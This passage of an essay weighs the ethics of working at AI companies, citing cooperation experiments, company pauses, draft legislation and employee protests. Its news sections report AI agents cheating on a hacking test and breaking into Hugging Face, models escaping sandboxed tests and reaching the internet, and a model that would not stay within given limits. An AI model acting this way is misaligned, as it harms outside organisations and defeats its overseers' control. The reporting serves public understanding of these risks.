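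Others go further and say their capability work does more good than harm, because they want their company to influence how AI develops. Someone can hold this view, regret speeding up the race, and say she would quit if enough people at rival companies did too. She would then be in an assurance game, and could test her sincerity with a conditional pledge like the one about shares.

Staying in order to sound the alarm later is harder than it seems. As the danger grows, companies will probably restrict the most important information to senior staff, so a new hire may never see it. Managers may also keep an employee who has reported one problem away from the next. And if the evidence builds up gradually, with no single alarming moment, she could spend years waiting for a document that would convince a senator.

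### Open refusal and secret sabotage

An employee who refuses openly tells her manager that she won't work on the next model and accepts the consequences, while one who sabotages the work agrees to do it, then introduces errors or takes three weeks over a three-day job.

The best argument for sabotage is that the saboteur is less likely to be replaced. A manager who knows that nobody is doing a task will assign someone else, but he won't replace an engineer who seems to be working. Most people also accept sabotage in some circumstances. In 1944, the American intelligence service produced a manual that taught civilians in enemy territory to misplace tools, work slowly and hold long meetings. Those civilians could face prison or death if they refused openly.

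AI workers can resign, which makes a saboteur's deception much harder to excuse. She takes a salary for work she only pretends to do, and misleads colleagues who rely on it. She also decides alone that the danger justifies this, so nobody can check her reasoning. Her deception is hard to reconcile with calls for AI companies to be honest.

Sabotage could also easily increase the danger. An error in training code might disable a safeguard instead of delaying a launch, and the saboteur can't ask a colleague to check which it will do. If her managers find out, they will have good reason to distrust every worried employee and keep them away from important systems. The safety lead could lose her 200 units of influence because of what a stranger did. An employee who refuses openly at least tells managers what she objects to, and colleagues who share her objection may join her.

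George is useful in the laboratory only because he would do less for the weapons programme than the keener chemist. He deceives nobody by working normal hours without enthusiasm, but if he has to hide results to slow the research down, the argument for taking the job requires him to lie to his employer for as long as he holds it. An AI employee can decline overtime, insist on full tests and tell her manager why. Beyond that, she has to either do the job or refuse it.

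### How pay and friendships affect judgement

The safety lead has to guess how much influence she has. If she would lose $2 million in unvested equity by leaving, she has a strong motive to estimate it at 200 units when a stranger would say 40. She may not notice this bias. Her closest friends probably work at the company too, which makes it unpleasant to conclude that they should all resign.

Someone who joins a company to make it more careful may change a few minds, but her own views may also slowly shift under the influence of a thousand colleagues. Most people probably think they influence others more than others influence them, and at least some of them must be wrong.

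People who leave have biases too. A researcher who has given up a fortune will want to believe that the sacrifice made a difference, and a campaigner who has called her old friends sellouts can't easily admit that one of them prevented an accident. But employees who stay have more money at stake, and the pressure on them continues because new shares keep vesting.

Employees who stay can take some precautions without the company's permission. An employee can live on much less than she earns and save the rest, so that she doesn't need the salary to pay her mortgage. She can keep friends who have nothing to do with AI. Once or twice a year, she could ask someone outside the industry to go through her reasons for staying, and show that person what she has changed since last time, which shouldn't include merely being present when decisions were made.

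An employee can also write down in advance what would make her leave. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed something similar in "Principles for the AGI Race" (2024). He advised people in a race to have an exit strategy, to compare the danger of racing with the harm if an opponent won, and to notice when they can no longer uphold their principles. He also warned against giving power to unaccountable people or structures, which is a useful standard for judging an employer.

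These commitments work badly if they are vague. Irving points out that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, so a promise to pause that depends on such evidence is hard to keep. An employee who promises to leave "if the company becomes reckless" has the same problem, because her colleagues will have a sensible explanation for every shortcut. She would do better to promise to leave if the company releases a model before the outside testers have finished, and to give a copy of that promise to a friend who will remind her.

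## Experiments and public records on voluntary contribution

An employee makes a conditional offer by agreeing to leave, or to give away shares, if enough colleagues do the same. Such offers are useful only if a fair number of people mean them. Economists have studied this for decades with a simple game about money.

### One round of the public goods game

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of her own money to put into a project that benefits the whole group. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, four players each receive 20 tokens, which they exchange for cash at the end. A player keeps whatever she doesn't contribute. The project then pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it, whoever put it there, so a player ends with:

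20 − her contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

Suppose the players give 4, 6, 8 and 5 tokens. The project holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each of them.

| Player | Gives | Keeps | Receives from the project | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 9.2 | 25.2 |
| B | 6 | 14 | 9.2 | 23.2 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 9.2 | 21.2 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 9.2 | 24.2 |

All four end with more than the 20 tokens they would have if nobody gave anything, but C, who gave the most, gains the least. If everyone gave all 20, each would end with 32. If one player kept all her tokens while the other three gave everything, she would end with 44 and they would end with 24 each.

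Each token contributed costs the giver 0.6 and earns the other three players 1.2 in total, which makes the game a four-player prisoner's dilemma. A player who cares only about her own money should give nothing, whatever the others do.

### How many people give if others give

Fischbacher and colleagues ran the game once with 44 students in Zurich. They asked each student how much she would give for every possible average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, by the other three members of her group. The students had a reason to answer carefully, because the experimenters picked one student at random in each group and set her contribution to her answer for the average the other three had actually given.

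Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Another 13, or about 30%, gave nothing no matter how much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The last three fitted none of these patterns.

So assurance matters to many people, but it would not persuade everyone. Only four of the 22 conditional givers matched the others' contributions exactly, and most gave somewhat less. An employee who says she will do her part if her colleagues do theirs may be sincere and still do a little less than they do.

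Fischbacher and colleagues think this helps to explain why contributions usually fall when people play the game repeatedly. For example, three willing players might each give 10 tokens in the first round, while a fourth never gives. In each later round, each willing player gives the average of what the other three players gave in the round before. Because that average includes the fourth player's zero, the willing players' contributions fall from 10 to 6.7, 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0, whereas they would have stayed at 10 without the fourth player.

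The experiment shows that many people contribute less when others don't contribute, but that doesn't mean the three are right to cut back. A third of the students gave nothing under any conditions, and that doesn't prove they owed nothing. Murphy would say that each of the three still owes her full share.

### Whether giving first draws others in

The students' answers also give a rough idea of what a leader could achieve. Suppose one player gives first, and the other three see her gift before they decide. If half of all people match what they see, each token she gives attracts another 1.5 tokens on average. The project then holds 2.5 tokens and pays her 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 token, so she breaks even. The group as a whole gains 1.5 tokens.

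She would probably lose a little in practice, since most conditional givers give less than they see others give. But she would lose much less by giving first than by giving alone, so "nobody else is doing it" is a weaker excuse for someone whose example others would follow.

This is only a calculation from what students said they would do, and it assumes that everyone is watching one person. In a group of four, a player who gives three more tokens raises the average that each of the others sees by one token. In a company with a thousand engineers, one more donor hardly changes the average. To lead others to give, an engineer who gives away her shares would have to tell her colleagues, and preferably ask a few of them to join her before she starts.

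### What changes when players can punish each other

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), 112 Zurich students played the same game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each other player had given and could then pay to reduce that player's earnings. The first point of punishment cost one token and took away 10% of the other player's earnings for that round. Further points were more expensive.

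Forty of the students stayed in the same group throughout, while the other 72 joined a new random group every round. The table gives their average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

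Contributions fell towards zero in both kinds of group without punishment, but stayed steady or rose with it. In the stable groups, 82.5% of students gave everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it.

When the rounds with punishment came second, contributions jumped in the first of those rounds, before anyone had punished anybody. The threat alone was enough to raise contributions, which it can do both by giving selfish players a reason to contribute and by giving willing players some assurance that the selfish ones will.

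Both free riders and other players gave more when others could punish them, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of fear from that of assurance. Fehr and Gächter counted students as free riders if they gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. Those students gave 10 to 12 tokens more in the rounds with punishment, which looks like fear of losing money. The rest had already been willing to give something. Their increase is what we would expect if they had been holding back for lack of assurance that others would give too, though they may also have been avoiding fines.

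Punishment lowered earnings at first, because the fine and the cost of imposing it both came out of the group's earnings. Stable groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, but changing groups did so only in the last two rounds. By the end, the gain was about 20% in stable groups and 10% in changing groups.

The players enforced the standard themselves, without any government, and Fehr and Gächter compare them to striking workers who ostracise strike-breakers. Colleagues in one company could perhaps do the same for a narrow rule, such as not signing reports on tests they haven't seen, if they could see who was breaking it, as the players could.

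### People in a simulated AI race

A generous player in the public goods game loses some of her money, but a careful player in a race can lose the whole prize to a less careful one. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave under this pressure in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited players online and analysed the choices of 338 people. The average age was 28, and nearly half were South African.

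Each player ran a company racing against one other. In every round she chose Safe, which moved her forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved her one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

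A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race. If she had chosen Unsafe in every round, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. If she had chosen it in half the rounds, the chance was half that. The expected earnings below are for a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Each player's earnings if both are always Safe | Each player's expected earnings if both are always Unsafe | Unsafe choices that people actually made |
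|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the Unsafe choices in that version aren't evidence of a harmful race. At 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect to lose nearly everything, but more than half of the choices were Unsafe.

One likely reason is that a player can win by leading by only half a step. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and her rival always chooses Safe. If she chooses Unsafe in one of the nine rounds, she faces a 10% chance of a setback but otherwise wins the full prize. Her expected earnings are about 99 units, compared with 59 if she always chooses Safe. Her rival gets less than nine. Real AI companies rarely lose everything by finishing just behind, so the game probably exaggerates the temptation to choose Unsafe.

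Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect her choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, but a pattern found afterwards is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. In the main analysis, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after her rival chose Safe would have about a 65% chance after her rival chose Unsafe. In another analysis, of a type the researchers had planned in advance, the chance rises only to about 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

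The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with those in front slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

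If people do copy their rivals, a company that is visibly careful may make its competitors a little more careful, and one that visibly cuts corners may start a race to do the same. This fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. But both sides could then truthfully say "we only race because they do," and one of them would still have to slow down first.

The risk in this experiment also fell only on the player who took it. An AI company that neglects safety may endanger millions of people who would not share in the prize. If setbacks had hurt strangers instead, some players might have been more careful for their sake, and others less careful because they themselves had nothing to lose.

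### When everyone shares the danger

In a collective-risk game, the players must together raise a target sum, or they may all lose whatever they kept. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that in the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the chance of losing everything was 90%, and in none when it was 10%.

When the chance of disaster was 10%, reaching the target was probably not worth the money, so those groups may have been sensible to miss it. It was clearly worth the money at 90%, yet half of the groups still missed it. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies will cooperate without an enforced rule once they are frightened enough. The results also suggest that disagreement about the size of the danger can hinder cooperation as much as selfishness does. An engineer who thinks the chance of disaster is 10% would want to contribute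 much less than an equally generous engineer who thinks it is 90%.

Researchers now run such games with language models as the players, which is cheaper than paying people, but the results are a poor guide to what people would do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested five models, and four contributed about as much when there was danger as when there was none and contributing helped nobody.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven models in simulated AI races with two to five players. The effect of adding competitors depended on the model. Changing the format in which a model gave its answers could also change its later choices, even though the rules stayed the same, so these simulations are weak evidence of how real engineers would make decisions about safety.

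### Voluntary taxes in the laboratory

*Giving to government* (Li, Eckel and colleagues, 2011), the experiment closest to the tax argument, tested whether people would pay the state money it didn't demand. An earlier version by Grossman, Eckel and colleagues (2008) describes the method in detail. Ninety-three undergraduates in Dallas each made 12 decisions about how to divide $20 between themselves and an organisation. Half the organisations were government agencies and half were charities with similar aims, such as the National Cancer Institute's gift fund and the American Cancer Society. The experimenters then picked one decision at random for each student and posted the cheque.

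On average, the students gave 22% of their money to government agencies and 27% to charities. Thirteen of the 93 never gave anything, and two always gave the full $20. The researchers suggest that people who complain about taxes may object more to being forced, or to having no say in how the money is spent, than to the government itself.

The students did have a say, because they knew which agency would get the money. In *Directed giving enhances voluntary giving to government* (2015), Li, Eckel and colleagues found that people gave more when they could give to particular agencies than when their gifts went to the general federal fund. The students in the first experiment also gave more to organisations they thought trustworthy and efficient, and these opinions affected gifts to government agencies far more than gifts to charities.

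An employee who wants colleagues to donate equity would therefore do better to name a testing laboratory and say what it will do with the money than to ask for sacrifices "for safety". It is harder to ask people to slow down voluntarily for the same reason. People who delay a model by six months get no record of what they contributed, and they can't direct the benefit to a cause they like.

### What people give to real governments

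The sums are much smaller outside the laboratory. The US Treasury has kept an account for gifts to the United States since 1843. According to Grossman and colleagues, it received $394,000 in the 2001 fiscal year, about a seventh of a cent per American. Since 1961, people have also been able to give specifically to reduce the national debt, and the federal income tax instructions have explained how since 1982.

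Gifts for a named purpose raised more money. Many American states let taxpayers add a contribution on their tax return to a cause such as wildlife conservation or breast cancer research. In 2002, 210 of these programmes raised $32.8 million, more than 80 times what the Treasury's gift account had received the year before. The average was still only about $156,000 per programme, and some of the programmes support private charities. By 2007 there were 318 programmes.

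These figures are old, and because they are totals, a few large cheques could account for much of the money. They do support the factual part of the tax argument, that hardly anyone who favours a higher tax pays it before the law requires it. They can't show whether those people should have paid, which is the question Cohen asked about himself.

The students gave 22% and the public gave almost nothing, and the difference probably has a lot to do with how each was asked. The students had just received $20 they hadn't earned, and a form asked how much they would like to give. Taxpayers have to give from their own earnings, usually without being asked. An employee who receives shares worth far more than she expected may feel a little like the students, at least on the first day of trading. After she has owned the shares for a year and chosen a house, she will probably feel more like the taxpayers,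 so if she means to give some of them away, she should sign the instruction early.

None of these people had close to a million dollars at stake. Someone who gives away a fifth of a large holding gives up much more money, but she still has far more than she needs, and it is hard to guess which would matter more to her. The students also gave anonymously, while an engineer who resigns has to explain herself to her manager and friends.

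The averages are least useful for predicting what the few researchers a company can't easily replace will do. If 30% of taxpayers refuse to give, the treasury loses roughly 30% of the gifts, but if 30% of a company's researchers would never leave over safety, the effect depends on which researchers they are. Five resignations from the team that designs the company's largest training runs could slow it more than fifty from elsewhere, and nobody can use experiments with students to predict what those five people will do.

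## What happened when AI companies held back alone

Some AI companies can slow down alone, at least for short periods. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and it was still a leading developer when it started again. Stopping for a year may be much harder, though, and a short stop may achieve little if rivals carry on.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

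In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind later followed to some extent by publishing their own safety frameworks, though they might have done so anyway.

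Anthropic dropped the promise in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change wrote the excuse from competition into company policy. That excuse has some merit, because a developer with a lead has more room for caution than one without. But a promise to pause requires nothing of a company until a model triggers it, and it gives the public little assurance if the company can rewrite it when the race gets closer.

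Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise shows that a company can drop a voluntary commitment under competition, but not what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the promise and paused.

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. While trying to cheat on the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026).

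On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons, the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training that prepared models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

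Anthropic had a similar problem. Its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with and might have done this even if OpenAI had carried on, so its response does not clearly show a rival following OpenAI's example.

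OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

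*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed those flaws and barred internet access before it restarted. OpenAI clearly gained something from the pause, and a rival such as Anthropic can't undo those security repairs by training faster. The repairs may be incomplete, though. In a separate review, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes when they reported in October.

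OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a finished model can cost more than pausing a training run, because the company has already paid for the training. But the developer can still use the unreleased model for its own research.

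There is some evidence that Anthropic, a rival, kept training models when OpenAI paused. It finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It had probably planned both runs well before then, so they don't show that it took over any of OpenAI's work. Nobody could hire many researchers or rent much computing power in 11 days anyway.

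### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, he feared that AI agents working together could seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported the call, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

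The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among developers on how fast to advance, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. It was willing to be inspected whatever its rivals did, but not to slow its training alone.

Two months later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR had spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models.

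METR's estimate that Anthropic doubled its pace suggests that the company hadn't tried slowing down before its chief executive asked everyone to. Although the doubling looks bad, it is weaker evidence that the request was insincere, because most of the year METR measured came before the essay, and a person can sincerely want a limit on the whole industry while keeping up with competitors.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes their work harder to check. He replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown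 Calls* (2026). His second reason is plausible but also very convenient for Anthropic.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A promise to stop at a threshold is weaker if careful people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

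### What the outside evaluators can see

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's essay by pledging that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies had started giving this access by December, but on quite different terms. The table compares the closest arrangement at Anthropic with one of the four at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
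| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Tools and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; the team must involve OpenAI before talking to others |
| Publication | No prior approval, with limited redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

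CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the first set of terms. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm, and pays it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's arrangement is therefore much better evidence that Anthropic kept its promise.

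Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Of the other three assessors, METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

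Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is glad that OpenAI did this when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks it falls short of the pledge, which seems right.

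The extra access could matter a great deal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents it considered less reliable than people.

This is the clearest case of a company following a rival's lead. Anthropic made an offer that didn't depend on anyone else, and OpenAI pledged to match it but then did somewhat less, rather like the conditional givers in the Zurich experiment. OpenAI had another motive, since it linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inspection is also fairly easy to match, because neither company has to train more slowly.

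### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

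To stop the model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could act in its place. Wiblin adds that a stop order would expire after 45 days and that the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it, so it would have to win nine times to keep one model switched off for a year.

The draft would also require developers to report serious incidents and submit to outside evaluation. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would in exchange override state rules on risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. Those rules cover most of what California's SB 53 requires.

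Many safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. Hashim also argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. Wiblin doubted that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent under the draft.

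Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI viewed Anthropic's draft bill more favorably. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered. He thought the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on regulators' power to write new rules, but better on auditors' access to information.

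Anthropic answered that the draft followed a framework it had already published and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". After the backlash, it promised revisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but attributed the problem to communication. According to Wiblin, the promised changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not let them halt a model themselves. Amodei later proposed letting regulators block the training of models that lack adequate safeguards, which goes further than the October draft.

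### Whether a company that pleads competition must support binding rules

A company that blames its rivals for its pace should welcome a law that slows every company, including itself. If it lobbies against such a law, it can no longer use Hobbes's excuse that no one is obliged to hold back when others won't.

By this standard, Anthropic deserves some credit for drafting a bill at all. Fear of the government explains the bill's weak power to stop a model better than competition does, since a stronger power would restrain Anthropic's rivals too. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has good reason not to want one hostile official to control its future.

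That fear justifies putting a judge between the official and the company, but not taking power away from the states, which could act when the federal government won't. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. There would still be a judge, but a president who wanted to protect a reckless company couldn't block every case. A company that rejects one kind of rule should be able to name another that would protect the public about as well.

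OpenAI faces a similar question. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, accuses the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI resisted being forced to do roughly what it now does voluntarily. It could say that it prefers a single national rule, which it has asked for, but that would be a more convincing reason to oppose the state proposals if a national rule existed.

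### Whether one leading company should shut down

Some people think a leading developer should go much further and shut down, announcing that it did so because nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe. AI companies often warn governments of the dangers but keep building. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business, politicians would find the warning much harder to dismiss, and other companies might start to believe that coordination was possible. It would have to be a leading company, because if a struggling developer closed, most people would take its stated reason as an excuse for failure.

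If the most careful company stopped building new models, it could spend its remaining money on safety research and on helping developers coordinate. The usual objection is that it would no longer be there to do safety research, but a lot of that research doesn't need the newest model. Investors might sue, but fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to continue work that the company thinks could kill everyone.

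A better argument against closing the company is that it could do so only once, and the government might not respond. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Closing an American company wouldn't obviously change his mind. The company's researchers would probably find jobs with its rivals, and its influence over rules and standards would fade.

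The disagreement depends on how much risk the company's closure would remove, how much its safety work prevents, and how much closing would raise the chance of an enforced rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the industry creates 100 units of risk, and that rivals would take over so much of the company's work that closing it removes only 3. Its safety work prevents another 10 that nobody else would prevent, so closing adds 7 units before any political effect. If an enforced rule would remove 50 units, closing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a rule by more than about 14 percentage points. If the safety work prevents only 2 units, closing is worthwhile even without any political effect.

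Nobody knows the real numbers, and the recent pauses provide little evidence about them because they were short and the companies resumed before anyone in government had to decide anything. A company unsure about closing could first stop for several months, on published terms. That would be a far larger test than any developer has tried, and the company could still decide not to close.

### What a few self-reported cases can establish

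By OpenAI's dates, its two pauses lasted 25 days in total. They are enough to refute a company's claim that it can't stop for two weeks, but they don't show whether it could withstand a six-month pause, during which it might lose customers and researchers and fall behind competitors.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Another escape could have frightened customers and brought more lawsuits, and in November California sued the company, citing the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. OpenAI's decision to stop is therefore weak evidence that a company will give up profit mainly for other people's sake.

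Companies also choose which acts of restraint to announce. They have good reason to publicise a pause after a scandal, but outsiders may never hear about a postponed training run or a rival that sped up in response. This could make restraint look rarer or more effective than it is.

METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess models at OpenAI. If either company pauses again, METR would be unusually well placed to find out whether the other trains more as a result, provided both companies give it the data and let it publish its findings.

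## What employees gave up, 2018 to 2026, and what followed

AI workers protested years before their companies tried pausing. Some risked a great deal of money, and a few protests changed what an employer did. It is often hard to tell whether one person's sacrifice caused what came next, especially in the most famous case.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In early 2018, Google staff learned that their company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Most of them probably gave up little by signing. About a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo, giving up their salaries and any unvested shares.

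In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, and in October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

How much the protest achieved depends on what the staff wanted. It didn't stop Project Maven, because other contractors took over the work. In 2024, the Pentagon gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, a $480 million contract for the Maven system. The protest kept Google out of weapons for less than seven years, until the company removed its ban on weapons work from its principles in February 2025. The signatures and the resignations came within weeks of each other, so nobody can say what the dozen resignations would have achieved alone.

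### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and he could lose his vested shares if he refused. He refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The New York Times put their value at roughly $1.7 million.

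In May, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox. Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel anybody's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the shares he was ready to lose.

In this case the cause is fairly easy to trace, because Piper exposed a specific policy and OpenAI dropped it almost at once. But the policy concerned what former staff could say, and dropping it didn't delay any model. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI such powers. He may not have read them closely before signing, but that would be a weak defence for a chief executive.

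In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI, which Burga (2024) covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. Several signed anonymously, so they evidently still had reasons to keep quiet after the exit agreements ended.

### Two resignations in February 2026

At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). They left for a variety of reasons.

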